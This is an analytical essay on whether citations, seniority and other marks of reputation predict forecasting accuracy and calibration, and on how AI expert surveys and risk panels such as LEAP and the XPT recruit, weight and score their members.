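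In the key-pressing experiment, averaging the forecasts of five academics chosen at random cut the average error by 55 points. Choosing the top quarter of academics on a marker that correlated at 0.2 with accuracy would have cut it by about 11 points, and using one that correlated at 0.5 would have cut it by about 28. These estimates are based on the real differences between the academics, which had a standard deviation of about 43 points by the Spearman–Brown formula. Their individual errors had a standard deviation of 56 points, but a good part of that was luck.

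### Why corrections cannot replace evidence

Combining these corrections adds no new data, and the result depends entirely on the reliabilities and the range of status that a defender of reputation chooses. Removing noise raises the pooled correlation from 0.19 to 0.32, and assuming twice the range of status raises it again to 0.56, which would make status a strong marker.

The corrections also widen the margin of error. When the real correlation is allowed to differ between workshops, the 95% interval around 0.19 runs from −0.05 to 0.40. After both corrections, it runs from about −0.17 to 0.87. Both intervals include zero, and the corrections don't strengthen the evidence that status and accuracy are related. They show how large the relation could be without contradicting the workshop data.

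Correcting for noise also magnifies correlations in the wrong direction. Among the 208 academic forecasters, more citations went with slightly lower accuracy, a correlation of about −0.16, or about −0.21 after correcting for noise in the errors. A sample of that size would have had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.19 in favour of citations, and would almost always have detected one of 0.3. Low power is therefore a poor explanation for this result, although the result comes from a single task.

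Both objections apply less to forecasting tournaments, because they recruit many volunteers and ask them many questions. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) estimate that sufficiently reliable scores require at least 100 questions, which the Good Judgment Project asked in each season. They reviewed more than 40 measures that might identify good forecasters and sorted them into five categories, roughly in order of how strongly they relate to skill. Past accuracy came first, and measures of expertise, including education, publications, media appearances and self-ratings, came last, behind psychological tests and records of behavior on the forecasting platform.

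Forecasting skill is predictable. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe it as a stable trait and say that people with good records tend to keep them. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that accuracy in the previous season was the best predictor of a forecaster's accuracy in the current one, whether or not the analysis excluded people who had made few forecasts. A lack of lasting differences between people is therefore unlikely to explain why reputation is a weak predictor in tournaments. But tournaments mostly score overall accuracy rather than calibration alone, and few of the volunteers are as eminent as the members of an expert panel.

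These larger samples make it unlikely that small studies have simply missed a strong link between reputation and accuracy. The question is more open for calibration, because hardly any large study has compared it with status, seniority or publications. Under the table's assumptions about hit rates, a study would need about 216 experts giving ten intervals each, or about 118 giving 40 each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Friedman's survey of national security officials was far larger than this, so breaking down its results by rank or length of service would be more informative than any correction to the workshop results.

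## How AI surveys and risk panels choose experts

People often want estimates about AI that can't be checked for decades, which makes it hard to know whom to trust. Organisers of AI surveys and panels have mostly chosen people by where they publish, how often other researchers cite them or where they work. Some organisers now score forecasts too, but their published results mainly compare experts with other groups. These results help more in deciding whether to ask AI experts than in choosing which ones to ask.

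### How people get onto the panels

In 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They received 352 responses, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019). One accepted paper was enough to qualify, so doctoral students could take part on the same terms as famous professors.

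For their 2012 survey, Müller and Bostrom invited the 100 most-cited authors in AI, members of a Greek AI association, and attendees of conferences on philosophy or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The AGI groups supplied over 40% of the 170 responses and expected human-level AI soonest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached random attendees at three AI conferences in 2018.

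The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2025, relies on reputation most openly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that they want the prominent experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists and economists, people who had written top-rated conference papers or worked on leading AI models, staff of policy institutes, and people from *TIME*'s lists of the most influential people in AI. The 76 participating computer scientists have a median of 7,100 citations, and ten of them are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI.

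LEAP also has 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Most finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in the US intelligence agency's tournament.

For its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, the institute advertised on blogs and Twitter and reviewed the backgrounds of hundreds of applicants. It ended up with 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters.

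The AI Digest, a website about AI developments, required no credentials for a survey on what would happen in 2025. It recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as fairly junior. About 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

| Survey or panel | How people got in | Size | Scoring |
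|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's 2016 survey | Papers at two conferences | 352 responses | Any payment did not depend on accuracy |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Random selection at three conferences | 157 experts | Four calibration questions, without scores against the outcomes |
| XPT, 2022 | Review of background for experts, past accuracy for superforecasters | 169 people | Scores on 38 questions so far |
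| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Open to anyone | 421 people | Ranking by accuracy |
| LEAP, since 2025 | Citations, conference papers, employer or recommendation for experts, past accuracy for superforecasters | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public | Prizes for accuracy |

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. According to the UN's *Panel Members* page, they come from all five UN regions and from universities, companies, civil society, governments and the technical community. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio's publication record may explain his selection, but Ressa must have been chosen for other reasons.

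### Who accepts the invitation

Of the 4,013 people on LEAP's lists, 280 completed at least one survey. Most of LEAP's other 59 experts presumably joined through invitees' recommendations. Eminence seems to have had little effect on who took part. Half of the respondents had more than ten years' experience, compared with 56% of invitees. The top-cited computer scientists who responded averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for those invited.

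Opinions and employers had more effect on who responded. Effective altruism is a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and some of its members work on catastrophic risks from AI. People with ties to it made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents, while staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that respondents more closely resemble the invitees, and this barely changes the results.

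In other surveys, the answers have depended heavily on where people were recruited. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when a single AI system would be able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. After adjusting for occupation, region and gender, they found that attendees of a conference on human-level AI expected this in less than half as many years as attendees of two mainstream conferences. Occupational role, the survey's closest measure of seniority, made no clear difference. An organiser could therefore get very different forecasts from two equally eminent panels, and nobody yet knows which conference's attendees were right.

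### Forty-one experts who were certain

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also tried to identify the good forecasters among their respondents by asking for the probability of four events that could plausibly happen within three years. One question was about fully self-driving cars. Another, put to people at the first two conferences, was whether an OpenAI system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2.

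Some outcomes were still unknown when the researchers analysed the survey, so they used a shortcut they call naïve calibration. They separated out anyone who had answered 0% or 100% to any of the four questions, reasoning that nobody without inside information can be certain about the future. Of the 157 experts, 41 (26%) gave at least one such answer.

These answers are a sign of overconfidence but a poor measure of calibration. An expert who types 0% for an event she believes has one chance in 200 has only rounded her answer. A colleague who gives 95% to four events that don't happen is much worse calibrated, but the shortcut would rank him among the better forecasters.

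The experts who claimed certainty expected powerful AI at about the same time as the others. The widths of the two groups' ranges differed significantly only for the two scenarios in which AI could do 99% of human tasks, and the paper does not state which group's were wider. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They did not test whether academics or executives were more likely than students to claim certainty, so we can't tell from the 26% figure whether seniority helps. The deadlines have now passed, so anyone with the original answers could score them against what happened instead of relying on the shortcut, although four questions are very few.

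### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The XPT was a better test, because 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

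On AI, however, the experts did better. The table gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
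| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models probably contributed to all four results, so the results were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. These questions were also among the biggest surprises in the set of 38, so they make both groups look worse calibrated than a score over all 38 would.

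The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology too, and there they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 0.60 million tonnes a year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32, and the actual figure was 0.01.

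So experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected rapid change in their own field, and it happened to occur. The cancer researchers and grant reviewers who forecast research results were also too optimistic about work close to their own. A test that uses only AI benchmarks, which are standard problem sets for comparing AI systems, can't distinguish an understanding of AI from a general habit of expecting progress.

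Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, also did better than the typical individual in the tournament. They did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone scoring AI experts should compare them with rules like these, because an expert who can't beat the rules adds little to the forecast, even if they know a great deal about AI.

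From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared calibration more directly in a smaller forecasting experiment on AI benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the best-calibrated forecasts were Steinhardt's own and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Superforecasters working through the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The researchers may have learned from the first year's results or followed the new models more closely.

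Both comparisons suggest that a good record in geopolitical forecasting isn't enough to forecast AI well, but they don't show that the most eminent AI researchers forecast better than the rest.

### The median expert and recent benchmarks

LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on a difficult programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

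The benchmark had only 15 problems at the time, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. The four leading systems had each solved one, the experts' forecast amounted to about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was clearly too low, but a miss of about three problems is less surprising than the percentages suggest.

A well-calibrated expert's medians should be too low half the time, so a single low forecast is not in itself evidence of poor calibration. LEAP usually also asks for 25th and 75th percentiles, and the range between them should contain the truth about half the time. If 33% was also above most experts' 75th percentiles, and the same thing happened on many unrelated questions, the experts would be overconfident. The institute's post doesn't give the 75th percentiles for 2026.

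The AI Digest's more junior forecasters did well on benchmarks but not on some other questions.

| Question | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
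| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The table shows that an openly recruited crowd with little seniority can make good benchmark forecasts. It doesn't show that juniors forecast AI better than LEAP's prominent experts, because the two groups answered different questions at different times, and the table gives the crowd's median, which is usually more accurate than its members. Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

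### Comparing eminent AI experts with their colleagues

None of these results shows whether highly cited AI researchers are better calibrated than less-cited ones. The institute's account of the XPT results compares experts with superforecasters and the public, but does not divide the experts by citations, seniority or self-rated expertise. Its early LEAP results do divide experts by field, and Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. But similar forecasts don't show who is accurate or well calibrated.

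LEAP could provide the missing comparison. The institute knows the panellists' experience, has citation counts for most of the academics, and collects ranges from the same people every month. If experts' long-run hit rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points and the questions are unrelated, 20 resolved ranges from each of about 150 experts would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between citations and hit rate. LEAP has more than twice that many experts, though the number completing a survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third.

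The questions must also be unrelated to each other, which is a harder condition to meet. A year of benchmark results could favour optimists or pessimists whatever they know, just as the failed cancer replications favoured pessimists. If eminent researchers are more cautious about AI than their juniors, they will look badly calibrated in a year of rapid progress and well calibrated in a slow one, largely regardless of how well they judge uncertainty.

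LEAP's questions also cover electricity use, investment, hiring and the use of AI at work, which should help distinguish calibration from optimism or pessimism. An analyst could also check separately whether citations predict calibration on questions where progress was faster than expected and on those where it was slower. A marker that predicts calibration in only one group probably reflects optimism or pessimism.

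### Reputation as an entry requirement

An organiser who must choose a panel now can't wait for these results. The mildest way to use reputation is as an entry requirement, so that anyone above a certain level may join and reputation has no further effect.

The argument for such a requirement is that people need some knowledge to see how large their errors could be. The public's poor scores in the XPT support this argument, as do the narrow ranges the British public gave at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. But these results justify only a low requirement. An expert who has published one relevant paper, or who works on AI systems every day, probably meets it. On the Great Barrier Reef panel, published scientists had better hit rates than unpublished ones, but additional papers made no difference.

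LEAP set a higher requirement for recommended people, who had to meet the criteria for one of the other groups or have over 1,000 citations, or over 300 if they were PhD students or postgraduate researchers. This excluded only seven of those who enrolled, so it can't have harmed or improved the panel much. A citation requirement could do more harm in a young field. Someone who has spent three years testing AI systems for a company may have no publications but know more about next year's systems than a professor with 10,000 citations for work on older methods.

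Defenders of a high requirement can reply that a citation count is easy to check and hard to fake, while "relevant experience" leaves more room for favouritism. Informal judgements of expertise do have their own biases, but an organiser can avoid much of that bias by publishing a list of qualifying routes, such as a paper or a set period of technical work.

### Broad recruitment and equal weights

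Once candidates meet a modest requirement, recruiting more of them is usually a better use of effort than ranking them. In the XPT, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. Choosing the top quarter of candidates by a marker that correlates at 0.2 with skill would gain about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If most AI researchers underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise, surveying another hundred of them will make the average more precise, but it will still be too low. Surveys and panels therefore need to recruit people who learned about AI in different ways and hold different views, as well as more people of the same kind. The differences between attendees of closely related AI conferences show how much recruiting from a single source can affect the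 answer.

The objection to a broad panel is that enthusiasts are more likely to volunteer. LEAP's respondents were twice as likely as its invitees to have ties to effective altruism, and three-quarters of the AI Digest's forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Weighting the answers to match the people invited can correct for known differences, such as employer or affiliation, but not for unknown differences between busy professors who reply and those who don't. An open survey can't be weighted this way because it has no list of invitees.

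Equal weighting is the natural starting point for a panel of AI experts because nobody has yet shown which experts deserve more weight. Weighting by citations would assume that highly cited experts are better calibrated, which is still an open question. Weighting by scores would be better in principle, but with only five or ten related questions, it would mostly reward luck, including a view about the pace of progress that happened to be right.

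Equal weights don't guarantee a well-calibrated group forecast, because even the average of well-calibrated forecasts can be underconfident. Organisers should therefore score the combined forecast as well as the individual ones. They can then adjust it if, for example, its 50% ranges keep containing 70% of outcomes.

### A short scored test

Testing candidates on trial questions before the real ones takes more work than reading CVs, but the cost is manageable. LEAP's surveys have five or six questions and take the median expert 44 minutes, and LEAP pays each expert about $167 per survey. At those rates, a ten-question test would take about an hour and a half and cost roughly $330 a person, or $100,000 for a panel of 300.

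Organisers find it harder to get good trial questions than to get funding. In a settled field, they can use unpublished measurements or old records, but AI researchers may already know last year's benchmark results and can easily look them up. Questions about the next few months avoid this problem, but organisers have to wait for the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away that record calibration separately for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

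*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts about conscious computer systems, scored people partly on how well they predicted their own group's answers, which the organiser knows as soon as the survey closes. On a question about timing, specialists in AI research and policy predicted on average that their group's median would be 32%, but it was 50%. Specialists in philosophy, science and social science predicted 33.2%, and their median was 35%.

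Scoring experts on how well they predict their peers' answers measures what they know about their colleagues. A researcher who talks to many others could score highly even if her whole profession is wrong, and a well-calibrated researcher who rarely talks to colleagues could score poorly. The method may help when no other answers are available, but someone would first have to show that people who predict their peers well are also better calibrated about the world. LEAP also uses its panel's own answers to settle some questions, such as which description of AI progress the average panellist will choose in 2030.

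The strongest evidence against relying on a test comes from the superforecasters. They qualified through a much longer test, a tournament whose seasons each lasted about nine months, as Atanasov and Himmelstein describe. Yet they did no better than experts in the XPT overall and worse on the AI benchmarks. Skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently doesn't replace knowledge of AI. Defenders of testing can reply that organisers should test people on AI questions. They can also point out that the superforecasters, who were chosen without regard to their publications, did about as well as specialists across several fields that most of them had never worked in.

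A short calibration test is better for training experts and warning the organiser than for excluding people. Experts whose 50% ranges miss nine of ten varied outcomes should learn this before they answer the questions that matter. Excluding people who missed six would mostly exclude those who were unlucky rather than poorly calibrated.

### Publishing the scores

A panel that doesn't test its members in advance can still score them as outcomes become known. Publishing the scores helps readers decide how far to trust the panel, and gives its members the kind of feedback that stock-market analysts get but most AI researchers lack. LEAP has also begun to repeat questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the eighth wave repeated a question from the first, so readers can start to see whether panellists change their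 minds as evidence comes in.

Badly designed rewards can also encourage forecasters to give dishonest answers. LEAP bases its accuracy prizes on proper scoring rules, which give people the best expected score when they report what they believe. Under the Brier score, which is one such rule, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance should expect a worse score if she says 90%. The incentive to be honest weakens if only the top few people win prizes, because bold forecasters are more likely than moderate ones to finish first.

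Famous experts may refuse to take part if their scores will appear beside their names, because they have more reputation to lose than students do. This is a good reason not to publish individual scores without consent, but organisers can still divide the panel into quarters by citation count and publish the hit rate for each. That would embarrass nobody and would show whether more-cited experts are better calibrated, a question that AI panels have left open.

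### Knowledge, arguments and legitimacy

The best case for choosing eminent people is that panel members have to do more than state probabilities. They also have to notice which questions matter, explain how a risk might arise, and recognise when a proposed measure couldn't work. A researcher who built the systems under discussion may be indispensable for this even if her 80% confidence intervals contain the truth only half the time.

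Organisers can use a prominent specialist's arguments without adopting her numbers. A panel could ask prominent specialists to set out the evidence and then collect probabilities from everyone, including people with better forecasting records. LEAP already asks panellists to explain their forecasts and gives prizes for the best explanations as well as for accuracy. But listeners tend to trust confident and famous speakers more than they should, so the organiser should collect a first round of private estimates before the specialists speak.

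Panels also have reason to choose members for legitimacy. Governments are more likely to accept an assessment from people they recognise, and countries with no member on a panel may reject its conclusions however well calibrated its members are. The UN panel's mix of regions and professions makes sense for a body that has to speak to every government.

LEAP's emphasis on prominence also makes sense if the aim is to find out what the people who advise policymakers believe. Replacing a famous researcher with a better-calibrated unknown would then be a mistake, just as a poll of senators shouldn't replace them with better-informed citizens. But some readers want to know how likely something is, and an accurate survey of prominent opinion can be a poor estimate of that. Organisers can serve both kinds of reader by publishing the panel's forecasting record next to its forecasts.

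### When the question is decades away

Defenders of choosing experts by reputation can also object that skill on short-run questions may not carry over to distant or unprecedented ones. Someone might predict next year's benchmark scores well by extending a trend line, but that doesn't help in judging whether AI could escape human control in 2060. A person who has thought for 20 years about how such systems work might judge that question better.

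The XPT results give this objection some support. The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters would hardly have changed the panel's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

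Nobody can yet compare forecasters' short-run accuracy with their accuracy about 2100, so it is not known whether short-run skill carries over. Some questions won't allow a useful comparison even then. In another of the institute's projects, a group of experts worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group consisting mainly of superforecasters put it at 0.12%. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the sceptics will have given that outcome a 99.88% chance and the worried experts 80%. Someone who initially thought each group equally likely to be right should then be only about 56% confident in the sceptics.

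Reputation is an even weaker guide to accuracy about distant risks than a good short-run forecasting record. Citations also record past success at a different task, and nobody has shown that they predict accuracy about such risks. A good short-run record at least shows that a person's probabilities have matched the facts on something. There is also some reason to expect calibration to carry over better than knowledge does, because Lawson, Larrick and Soll found that overconfidence is a fairly stable trait. Someone who habitually gives ranges that are too narrow for next year will probably do the same for 2060, about which she knows even less.

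To make their disagreement easier to test, the two groups in the institute's project looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk. The next set of XPT questions also resolves in 2030, when the institute plans to compare short-run accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years. If people who did well on the first set do well again, a short record should get more weight on longer questions, though extrapolating from eight years to eighty will still require judgement.
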